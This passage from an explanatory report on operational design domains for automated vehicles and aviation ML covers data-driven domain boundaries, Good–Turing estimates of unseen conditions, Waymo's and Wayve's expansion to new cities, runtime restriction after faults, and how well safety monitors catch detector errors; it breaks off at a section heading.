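| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.45 at 2,000 ft |
| Inlier | An error puts the data point inside the domain | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft |
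| Novelty | Inside the domain only because a parameter is missing from it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Some corner cases cannot occur. No aircraft stands still on a runway at 15,000 feet, because there are no runways that high, so Kaakai and colleagues treat this combination as an outlier.

The categories help developers to choose a remedy. Software can reject an outlier, and a second, independent sensor can expose an inlier. Novelty data is the hardest to handle. The take-off domain lists only speed and altitude, so nothing in it distinguishes warm air from cold, and the model gives the aircraft at Mach 0.3 the response meant for Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if a monitor could recognise novelty data in operation, the developers would already have included the missing parameter. Occasionally the output is odd enough for a range check to catch it. Otherwise,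 even a data-centric domain depends on people choosing the right parameters during design.

### Drawing the boundary from records

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by Christensen and colleagues at DLR, describes a way to compute the boundary of the ODD. Each record is a point with one coordinate for every parameter. The method assigns each point a function that peaks there and falls off with distance, combines these functions, and counts every place where the result is above a threshold as inside the ODD.

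1. The team sets aside some of the records for later. It merges records that are closer together than the sensors can distinguish, because duplicates would distort the typical distance between points.
2. Around each remaining point i, it defines an affinity that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away:

   aᵢ(x) = exp( −½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ )

   The sum runs over the parameters k.
3. It sets the widths σ from the data. If d is the median distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, N is the number of points and dᵢₖ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour along parameter k, then, apart from a tiny minimum value,

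   σᵢₖ = d² × ln N × exp( −dᵢₖ / d )

   An isolated point gets a narrow hill, since one stray record is weak evidence about the conditions around it.
4. It combines the affinities:

   a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

5. If the team knows of conditions that must stay outside, it shrinks the nearest hills until the combined affinity at each of those points is below a chosen limit.
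6. It uses the records from the first step to set a threshold. With 999 of them and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 100th-lowest affinity among them.

A new condition is inside the ODD if its combined affinity reaches the threshold. For example, if three recorded points give it affinities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and the rest give it affinities near zero, the combined value is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.84. The sixth step guarantees that the method will wrongly exclude at most 10 per cent of future records, provided they come from the same source as the old ones. It does not guarantee any limit on how often the method wrongly includes a condition.

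Christensen and colleagues also pair each ODD with a function that turns conditions into outputs, and call two ODDs similar if their functions produce the same set of outputs, ignoring input regions of zero volume. In their example, one ODD contains pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 2, and its function outputs the sum. The other contains numbers from 0 to 2, and its function outputs the number itself. Both functions produce every number from 0 to 2, so the ODDs are similar.

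This definition is of little use for judging a step. If a shuttle sometimes brakes and sometimes doesn't, it produces the same two outputs by day and at dusk, so its ODD would be similar before and after the extension. The paper notes that the definition ignores meaning, frequency and danger. Its experiments use a more practical measure, overlap, the volume that two regions share divided by the volume they cover together.

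The synthetic tests used regions whose true shape the team knew. With 1,000 points and a threshold of 0.5, the estimated region's overlap with the true one was 0.86 for two separate discs and 0.78 for a banana shape. The convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points, scored 0.49 and 0.34 because it also encloses the empty space. The two methods did about equally well on a ring. Established statistical methods ranked points in the two-dimensional regions about as well, and sometimes slightly better.

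The method did much worse on a region with five parameters. At the same threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the region. Setting the threshold from held-back records mostly fixed this. In separate tests on three regions, including the five-parameter one, the method then excluded at least 93.6 per cent of outside points, and its rate of wrong exclusions stayed close to the target.

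For the aviation case, the team used VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system from the coverage study described earlier, and a horizontal counterpart that advises pilots to turn. The team took 622,110 points from the records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. It then compared the results with the known ODDs, using a million test points per system.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
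|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 10% wrong exclusions | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Accepted points that were inside the known ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Points inside the known ODD that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted a condition that it should have rejected, but it left out much of the known ODD because the recorded encounters did not cover those parts. The last row probably overstates the method's performance, because half of the test points were recorded points that the team had moved slightly. In the vertical test, these moved points make up about 63 per cent of the points inside the known ODD, and the method accepted at most that same share at any threshold above zero. It may therefore have recognised hardly any of the points drawn evenly from the whole domain.

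In another test, the team removed all records of aircraft within 300 feet of each other vertically and 8 seconds or less from their closest approach. The convex hull still counted 54.7 per cent of points in this region as inside the ODD. The kernel method counted 4.2 per cent, which fell to 0.55 per cent after the team marked the region's points as forbidden.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

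Developers can't tell from a map of the records how often the system will meet something the records don't include. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) report in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* that Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, which Good later forgot.

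The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, N₁, divided by the number of observations, n. If 40 types of condition occur once each in 10,000 observations, about 0.4 per cent of future observations should be of types not yet recorded.

One way to see why is to remove one observation from the data and check whether its type appears among the rest. The type will be missing if it occurred only once. So N₁/n is the share of observations that would have been new, given all the others, and the next observation should be new about as often.

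Chang and colleagues compare several margins of error. A common one, for 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are 30 of those, the estimate of 0.4 per cent has a range of about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If no type occurs exactly once or exactly twice, this formula gives zero with no margin at all, which is too good to be true. Another of their intervals then puts the upper limit at about 0.04 per cent for 10,000 observations. There is also a limit on how bad the estimate can be for any distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case risk, measured as mean squared error, at no more than 0.6179/n, which for 10,000 observations means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points.

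All this assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution. Video frames are far from independent. If a shuttle meets a horse once and films it for ten seconds, the horse appears in hundreds of frames, so counting frames would make horses seem common. The developers should count encounters or trips instead.

A new region breaks the second assumption. The 0.4 per cent estimate applies to the town where the shuttle collected its data, and it would be the same even if the next town had trams on every street. Suppose the developers make 500 observations in the next town, and 50 of them are of types that occur only once there and never in the old town. They should expect about 10 per cent of future observations in the new town to be of types they have not seen in either town. If they pool the data, and none of the 40 types seen only once in the old town appears in the new data,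 the estimate is 90/10,500, or 0.9 per cent. That figure would be right only for a service that continued to make 20 observations in the old town for each one in the new.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to types that have been seen, but too rarely to learn from. Blind-spot mass is the share of future observations whose type has fewer than τ examples in the data:

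B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all types x with N(x) < τ

P(x) is the probability of type x and N(x) is the number of examples of that type. With τ = 1, this is the unseen share that Turing estimated. Pal and colleagues set τ to 5 and measured 94.9 per cent in each of two very different datasets. One contained 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, of activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling. The other contained 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

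They conclude that, in any field, most of what a system meets in use has too little data behind it. The evidence is weaker than the matching figures suggest, mainly because the result depends on how finely the types are divided. The motion data reached 94.9 per cent only after the team had split each activity by small differences in sensor tilt and movement intensity. The five activities for which the paper gives counts each have over 120 recordings, so none of the five would count as a blind spot if the team had sorted by activity alone. In a public dataset, the same 1,533 recordings formed 14, 44 or 78 types depending on the definition, and blind-spot mass rose as the types became finer.

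Pal and colleagues also didn't use the Good–Turing formula for the measured values. They took each type's observed share as its probability, which gives unseen types a probability of zero. This shortcut makes little difference here. The sum of Turing's estimates for types seen zero to four times is at least as high as their figure.

Nor does a rare type have to be a failure. The paper splits accuracy into two parts:

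accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported types + B × accuracy on the rest

Suppose B, the share of cases outside the well-supported types, is 95 per cent, and the model is 99 per cent accurate on the well-supported types. Overall accuracy is then 81 per cent if the model gets 80 per cent of the remaining cases right, but 97 per cent if it gets 97 per cent of them right. Only testing can establish its accuracy on those cases. The breakdown of B by type may be more useful than the total, because the team can use it to choose what to record next.

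### Gaps in the data and readability

A domain built from data has the same gaps as the records. If the shuttle has never run in snow, the method will put snow outside the ODD, even if the shuttle could handle it. For conditions that nobody happened to record, this is the safer mistake, because the system stays out of conditions for which it has no evidence. There is no such protection if the records omit a whole parameter, as with air temperature in the take-off example, or if they include dangerous conditions, which Christensen and colleagues note remain inside the ODD unless someone marks them. They have not tested what happens if some of the marks are wrong.

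The other complaint is that hardly anyone can read the resulting formula, which has 622,110 terms. An operator may not need to read it, because software can calculate the affinity and warn as it falls. But a permit has to state the limits in words, and an inspector would struggle to enforce a formula that long.

Some translation is possible. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) presents SEDE, a method that groups the images on which a network fails and uses a simulator to generate similar images, some that cause failures and some that don't. An algorithm then finds rules that separate them, such as "the network tends to fail when one head angle is above 10 and another is above 50". Engineers can read such a rule and act on it. But the rules can only use parameters that the simulator has, so SEDE only partly answers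 Ryan and McDermid's doubt about translation.

Few people who hold this view want to abolish the written ODD. Christensen and colleagues offer their method as a supplement to expert knowledge and as one piece of evidence in a safety case. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), experts first describe operational scenarios. The developers use these to write an ODD for the whole system, and then a more detailed one for the learned component.

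At each step, a team could compare the written domain with the one computed from records. Where the written domain covers conditions that the records don't, the team needs more data or a tighter limit. Where the records fall outside the written domain, either someone has been operating outside the permitted conditions or, as with the cargo aircraft, the written domain is too narrow. The team must still test the network where the two agree, because a network can fail inside its ODD, as the runway detector did on a fifth of the images there. For the shuttle from the first section, the comparison would have shown that there were no records of a wet road at dusk.

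## The view that a general system carries its competence into new conditions

Each extension gives developers a new region to test, whether they write the domain down or compute it from records. Some companies that build one driving system for many places expect this testing to shrink as they expand. They argue that most of driving is the same everywhere and that experience in one city improves the system in all the others. If they are right, an extension would need new evidence mainly about how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

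Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, is the best-known example. According to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo compares the system's driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. Waymo says these peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city".

### Why competence might carry over

The shuttle from the first section shows why this view is plausible. Its motion planner could always drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the detector picks up a pedestrian. This rule is as valid on ice as on a wet road. Suppose the shuttle can brake at only 1 m/s² on an icy street and the detector still reaches 60 m. With the same reaction time as before, the rule allows 37 km/h. If falling snow also cuts the detection distance to 40 m, it allows 30 km/h. The developers don't have to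 establish the rule again, but they need evidence for the new braking and detection figures, and for the shuttle's ability to notice ice before it has to brake.

A neural network may learn the equivalent of such a rule from examples, without storing it explicitly. One part of the network, the encoder, turns sensor readings into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the scene. Later parts use the embeddings to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. If a cyclist in Detroit produces much the same embedding as a cyclist in San Francisco, the later parts can treat them alike without more training.

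Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large "foundation model" with two encoders. One combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, which processes images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, so it can draw on knowledge that did not come from driving. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is physically clear, the vision-language model can still prompt the car to take another route.

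Waymo uses retraining to spread experience across its fleet, so a mistake in Phoenix can change how the cars drive in Miami. Software called the Critic identifies poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, tests the result in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

One weakness of this arrangement is that Waymo adapts the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents slush badly, the car may mishandle slush, the simulator may portray it wrongly and the Critic may miss the mistake. Tests on real roads and closed courses are less exposed to this problem, and they make up a large part of Waymo's work before it extends its service.

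### Waymo's procedure for snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps for extending the company's service to snow. It begins by dividing snow into conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and from icy patches to snow piled along the roadside. Waymo had driven regularly in upstate New York, the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and had collected tens of thousands of miles of data in such conditions. At the time, its cars had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver. The snow data come to at most about a tenth of one per cent of that, so the plan depends on the other miles being useful in snow too.

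Next, in the design step, Waymo adds to its existing models instead of building a separate driving system for winter. The system learns to tell snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface apart, and adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Each car shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in the same city. Heating elements and a cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

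Waymo then validates the result on real roads in snowy cities such as Detroit and Denver. It uses closed courses to test extreme situations, such as losing traction on ice. In simulation, it can keep testing through the summer and try events too rare to wait for, such as a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans.

Finally, the extension has to pass Waymo's internal safety review, and the company sets guidelines for when the cars will operate in local conditions. Waymo doesn't say how many snowy miles or simulated storms are enough.

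The company follows a similar order for new places. Waymo (2026) reported in April that it had tested the system on a closed course in London, and that local professionals had driven the cars by hand for tens of thousands of miles. It used those miles to train the system in a simulated London, then let the system drive with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo also began with manual driving in Sacramento (Waymo, 2026), even though it had long run a service in San Francisco, in the same state. In a July post, Waymo (2026) said that the first driverless rides in four other American cities were for employees.

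In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments" but says it completes a thorough validation before driverless operation in any new area. The operational design domain in the filing includes all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway", though ISO would presumably want a measurement in place of "widespread".

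*Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reported that Waymo started testing without drivers in downtown Detroit in October 2026. A month later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the Michigan winter as an upcoming test for both Waymo and Tesla.

### What a new release has to show

Waymo applies the same kind of readiness analysis to a major software update, a new area and a new type of vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, lists the twelve criteria they use.

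| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from any that fail |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to other people's dangerous moves, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive driver |
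| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with the traffic laws that apply |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
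| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Missing or weak requirements, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service, with suspension as an option |

Some of this work should carry over well, such as an analysis of a faulty brake sensor, which should hold in both Dallas and Denver. But compliance with traffic law has to be checked wherever the law changes, and collision risk depends on the streets. Favarò and colleagues allow reviewers to combine tests of the new release with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". Deciding how much weight to give the earlier data is a separate statistical question.

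Waymo can also approve a release with limits. It can leave out a new condition, such as denser fog, until it has more confidence in the system. It can introduce the release gradually and cap the fleet's total mileage. It can also decide how much of that mileage each city gets, because a permitted condition, such as heavy rain, may be much more common in one city than in another.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), researchers asked practitioners at several companies how they test automated driving, and none reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. Outsiders can therefore see what kinds of evidence Waymo collects for a new city, but not whether Waymo needs less evidence than it did for the previous city.

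### One model in 90 cities

The British company Wayve relies more heavily on generality. Its system is "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network goes from sensor data to driving decisions. It does not use the detailed city maps that Waymo prepares as an extra input for its own system. For *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), Wayve took one model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, with no retraining and no region-specific code. Wayve had never run the system in 62 per cent of the 90 cities. It had only sparse data from carmakers and other partners for 47 per cent, and no data for 14 per cent, or about 13 cities.

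Wayve's system drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas, and always with a human supervisor. It averaged roughly 110 hours per city. The drives are good evidence that the model can cope with a wide range of roads, but weaker evidence that it could do so alone, especially since Wayve does not report how often the supervisors took over. By February 2026, Wayve was claiming "zero-shot" driving in more than 500 cities, according to The Robot Report. Wayve uses the term to mean that it did not fine-tune the model for a city beforehand, though it may have had some data from there.

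Wayve's earlier results suggest that some local data are still valuable. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the company's British system performed worse when it was first taken to the United States. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and another 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement and performance comparable to that in Britain. A new type of vehicle also needed some data of its own, and Automotive World reports an eightfold improvement after 100 hours of driving with it. Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, claims to have moved its system to a new Volvo truck without any new data, real or simulated.

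Waymo objects to end-to-end systems mainly because their decisions are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't simply be restarted when they do. Waymo therefore runs a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

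Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace experience without a human in the car, because a supervisor may make a difficult situation easier without noticing. This is a fair challenge to Wayve's 10,000 hours, and the same problem limits what Waymo can learn about a new city while its specialists are still in the car.

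### Fine-tuning for a country and then for a vehicle

Some differences between places are beyond the reach of general competence, however good it is. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, list several ways in which the data a system meets in operation can differ from the data its developers used. Two of them matter most here. Let X be the scene and Y the right response:

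- covariate shift: P(X) changes, but P(Y | X) stays the same
- concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, but P(X) stays the same

Snow is mostly a case of covariate shift. The scenes are new, but the right response to a child on the road is still to stop. Traffic rules can produce concept shift. A red light in the Bronx may look just like one across the city boundary in Yonkers, but drivers are usually allowed to turn right on red after stopping in Yonkers and not in the Bronx. More experience of red lights won't settle which rule applies. Developers can give the model its location as an input, but someone still has to find out the local rule and check that the model follows it.

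Driving customs also differ, and Ullrich and colleagues point out that defensive driving may work well among cautious drivers and badly among aggressive ones, while the reverse may be true of aggressive driving. For such reasons, they write that full generalization across all vehicles and environments is "neither expected nor appropriate". They also think it inefficient to train a new model from scratch for every combination of vehicle and environment, so they propose adapting a general model in two stages.

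The developers start with a base model that already drives well in a generic simulation, with a full set of high-quality sensors. For each country, human experts watch the model's possible paths through various scenarios and rate each one between 0 and 1. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate these ratings, then use it to fine-tune the driving model. Companies use a similar method to make chatbots follow human preferences. Because the ratings cover law, manners and ethics together, nobody has to write a separate formula for each.

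In the second stage, developers replace the simulation's ideal sensors with those of the actual vehicle, match the simulated handling to the vehicle's and continue training. This shows them early whether cheaper sensors are good enough. The model then runs in a real vehicle without controlling it, before it drives in field trials and finally in service.

Ullrich and colleagues also want companies to share what goes wrong. Developers would label the cause of each problem as general, specific to the environment or specific to the vehicle, so they know which models to update. Sorting the causes automatically is still unsolved. If a car brakes late on a snowy street in Oslo, the cause may be a weak camera, unfamiliar snow or a general fault in the car's planning.

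No experiment has tested this concept, which assumes that the base model already exists. Ullrich and colleagues say they cannot quantify the efficiency gain because there is nothing to compare it with. They don't know how many ratings a country needs, who would pay for them, whether the skills would transfer to a car with only cameras, or how finely to divide the world. They suggest starting with national borders, with one model perhaps serving several similar countries, but the red lights in New York show that a country can be too large a unit.

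### Recognising conditions without special training

A general system could also help a vehicle stay inside its ODD. The vehicle has to recognise the conditions in the ODD, and training a separate detector for each one takes a great deal of work. If a vision-language model can recognise a condition from a written description, developers could add "slush" to the conditions the vehicle recognises without first collecting thousands of labelled pictures.

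Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this view. They chose 232 concepts, mostly from the ISO taxonomy: 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as a sign that has become hard to read. They collected ten pictures of each concept, 2,320 in all, and labelled every picture with its main concept. They scored the models on recall, the share of pictures for which a model named that concept. None of the models had been trained for the task.

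The wording of the request made a large difference. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Prompt | Length in tokens, without the image | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One list of all the concepts | 1,371 | 0.40 |
| The same, then a request to check the answer | 2,793 | 0.36 |
| Identify the type of road first, then the concepts likely there | 372 | 0.22 |
| Five requests, each to a different "expert" (weather, signs and so on) | 2,117 | 0.59 |
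| Five experts with detailed steps for reasoning | 24,460 | 0.73 |

Asking for the type of road first did badly because a mistake at that stage ruled out the right answer later. In the comparison between models, using the best prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller Molmo-72B 0.45.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.73 is not good enough for an on-board sensor, since the vehicle might start driving in conditions outside its ODD. They recommend using the models for work that people can check, such as auditing a route in advance. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores probably understate what is possible now.

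The test design has limits that a better model would not remove. Recall alone doesn't penalise a model for naming absent conditions. In a second test, on street scenes from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, GPT-4o found 92 per cent of the labelled objects, but 18 per cent of its detections were wrong. On the road, a false detection might make the vehicle stop for no reason. Most of the 2,320 pictures show daytime conditions and only 120 show weather, so GPT-4o's lead over Gemini on weather, 0.72 to 0.69, amounts to three or four pictures. That is too few to support the paper's suggestion of choosing one model over the other for bad weather.

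Recognising a condition is also different from driving safely in it. A model that correctly identifies slush can make the car slow down or stop, but the developers still have to find out how the car handles in slush.

### What the view predicts

If competence carries over, each new place should need less new evidence than the last, at least among places of similar difficulty. Developers could measure this by the gap between the system's driving on arrival and its established baseline, the number of local changes they have to make, or the miles they drive before removing the specialist.

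Launch dates are a poor measure of how well a system's competence carries over to a new city, because they depend on permits, depots and business plans as well as on the software. Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* that in July 2026 Waymo was weeks away from driverless rides in Denver, ten months after it launched there. By September it had opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

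The order in which a company enters cities also affects how much evidence it needs for each one. A company that starts with a hard city and moves on to easier ones will need less each time, even if no competence carries over. Moving from sunny places to snowy ones may require more each time, even if a good deal carries over. Wayve's model did three times better in early tests in Germany than in its first American tests, according to Automotive World, which is what the view predicts. But Germans drive on the same side of the road as Americans, so the model had already learned one of the largest differences from Britain before it was tested in Germany.

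A more direct test is to compare, in the same place, a model trained only on local data with one also trained on data from elsewhere. Automotive World reports that Wayve's model did better in Britain, the United States and Germany when trained on data from all three than on local data alone. If the combined dataset was larger, this shows that foreign data helped, but not that it helped as much as the same amount of extra local data would have.

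The view would be weakened if developers had to make as many local changes in the fifteenth city as in the fifth, with the two cities equally difficult. It would also be weakened if fixes for one city repeatedly made driving worse in another, because the shared model would then be getting safer in one place and less safe in another. The most serious counterevidence would be a failure in something the developers had classed as shared and therefore not tested again. The shuttle's developers could have missed such a failure if they had treated wet-road braking as settled and tested only the detector at dusk. Waymo compares the whole system's driving with a baseline in each new city, which could expose such a failure if the comparison includes some wet evenings.

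## The view that a system should monitor and adjust its own domain while running

In the approaches so far, developers mostly decide before a system starts work where it may operate. Some engineers doubt that any domain fixed in advance can last while roads, weather and users keep changing. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, consider ODD exits inevitable in an environment that nobody can fully specify. On this view, safety depends on the system tracking its limits from moment to moment.

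The wet evening in the first section shows the appeal of this view. The developers had never tested a wet road at dusk, but a shuttle that kept comparing its stopping distance with its detection distance could have slowed to 42 km/h even if no one had foreseen that combination. The comparison would have required an accurate estimate of the detection distance, which was only 40 m. That distance is hard to estimate on the road because the shuttle can't measure how far away pedestrians are before it detects them.

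### From sensing to stopping

In the basic loop, the system senses current conditions, compares them with its ODD, restricts its behaviour as it nears a limit, and brings itself to a minimal risk condition if it leaves the ODD.

A change in conditions can be dangerous even if the ODD permits both the old conditions and the new ones. Fraunhofer's Institute for Cognitive Systems gives the example of a car following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. Suppose both are doing 100 km/h and the car behind takes 0.5 s to react. On a dry road it can brake at 6 m/s², and the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s², so the car behind has to stay 30 m back to be sure of stopping in time. If rain cuts those rates to 4 and 6 m/s², it needs 46 m, so a gap of 30 m is now 16 m too short.

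If the car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², its gap is safe again after about two seconds, mainly because a slower car needs less room. Until then, it relies on the car ahead not making an emergency stop. The institute therefore sets thresholds for how much braking the car must have available and how quickly it must be able to restore a safe gap. A car that can't meet them should stop driving and manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition.

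### When part of the system fails

A vehicle's abilities can change, as can its surroundings. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (2018), Colwell, Phan and colleagues proposed that a vehicle should respond to a fault by shrinking its ODD to what it can still handle. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes a working implementation.

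Suppose a sensor fault cuts the shuttle's daytime detection range from 60 m to 45 m. On a dry road the shuttle needs 39.1 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it can keep that speed. On a wet road it needs 55.2 m, so it has to slow to 44 km/h. Without runtime restriction, the developers would have to choose between ignoring the fault and stopping the shuttle whatever the weather.

Mut, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, develop a similar idea at DLR. In their example, the ODD requires a braking force of up to 2 kN and a healthy vehicle can supply 3 kN. If a fault leaves only 1.5 kN, the vehicle switches to an adapted ODD, in which it needs no more than 0.98 kN because, for instance, it drives more slowly or keeps a longer distance. If the fault leaves 2.3 kN, the original ODD stays in force. The numbers are only illustrative, but the team does not explain why the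 adapted ODD keeps a margin of about 50 per cent over the required force while the vehicle with 2.3 kN continues with a margin of 15 per cent.

They suggest reducing the maximum speed in proportion to the lost braking force. This is stricter than necessary, since braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A shuttle that lost half its braking on a dry road could keep its old stopping distance at 36 km/h, but the proportional rule would limit it to 25 km/h. In simulation, the team capped an impaired vehicle at 5 m/s in one run and 2 m/s in another. Neither run ended in a collision, so we can't conclude from them that the lower speed prevented one.

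Mut and colleagues argue that a vehicle that can keep driving is often safer than one that stops somewhere unfamiliar. In their approach, the vehicle stops only if it can't find a suitable adapted operational design domain (ODD).

### Stopping can be dangerous too

They have a point, because a stationary vehicle can cause a crash. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the safety of a stop depends on when and how the vehicle stops.

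Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a case in which even stopping may be unsafe. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to steer it through. Halfway, the connection fails and the operator loses control of the car. The automated system isn't designed for the site, so nothing on board can be relied on to find a safe place to stop. The car might brake in a straight line. Several members of the team had simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle behind, and judged it unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

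One proposal is that the ODD should end where the vehicle can no longer reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. A separate onboard system could perform the manoeuvre to reach that condition, which would let the remote operator take the vehicle to places where the main system can't drive.

This is a useful test for any extension. Suppose the shuttle's developers want to add a road tunnel with no hard shoulder. The tunnel is dry, evenly lit and free of pedestrians, so it may be the easiest stretch of the route to drive. But the developers also have to show what the shuttle will do if its lidar fails halfway through.

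### How missed snow changes the safety case

Loba and colleagues show how a developer could argue that ODD exits are safe, using trucks that drive themselves between logistics centres. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The main claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three narrower claims support it:

- The truck determines the current conditions correctly, including the type of road and the snowfall.
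- It recognises from these conditions that it has left the ODD.
- This recognition triggers the manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition.

The general template the team started from lacked the last claim. Without it, a truck could detect the snow, correctly classify it as an ODD exit and keep driving, and the safety case would still look complete. The team recommends correcting the template as well as the case so that later projects don't have the same gap.

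A truck that fails to detect heavy snow will keep driving in conditions it was not designed for. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of these failures as a safety performance indicator, a quantity measured in operation to check whether a claim still holds. If the rate passes its threshold, the developers look for the cause. They may decide that the threshold rested on a poor assumption and change the threshold. If the trucks really are missing heavy snow too often, the developers may have to narrow the ODD or fit different sensors, and then revise the safety case to match.

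Changing the threshold is much cheaper than changing the sensors, so a company that wants to keep its trucks on the road may be tempted to change the threshold first. Having someone outside the operating team approve such a change would be sensible.

The indicator also needs information from outside the truck, because the truck's log does not record snow that the truck failed to detect. Weather stations could supply this information. If they recorded heavy snow during 200 hours of driving and the trucks reported it in 180 of those hours, the trucks missed 10 per cent of the hours with heavy snow.

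### How much the monitors catch

All of this depends on the monitors. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds on the runway detector described earlier. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the written ODD. Another rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges was unusual compared with the training data. The third used the boxes around the network's internal values. The rates below are calculated from their published results on 2,212 images.

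| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Written ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and the team takes this as evidence that they complement each other. But the monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance.

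The checks were more useful against some kinds of image damage than others. In the heaviest artificial fog, the check on image properties caught 96 per cent of the detector's errors but also rejected 94 per cent of the images that the detector got right. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the errors.

These were deliberately simple monitors on a small detector, and better ones surely exist. Dario and colleagues say that the number of false alarms is still too high for safety-critical use. On the road, each false alarm could cause an unnecessary stop, so a more sensitive monitor does not always make the vehicle safer.

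### Limits learned from experience

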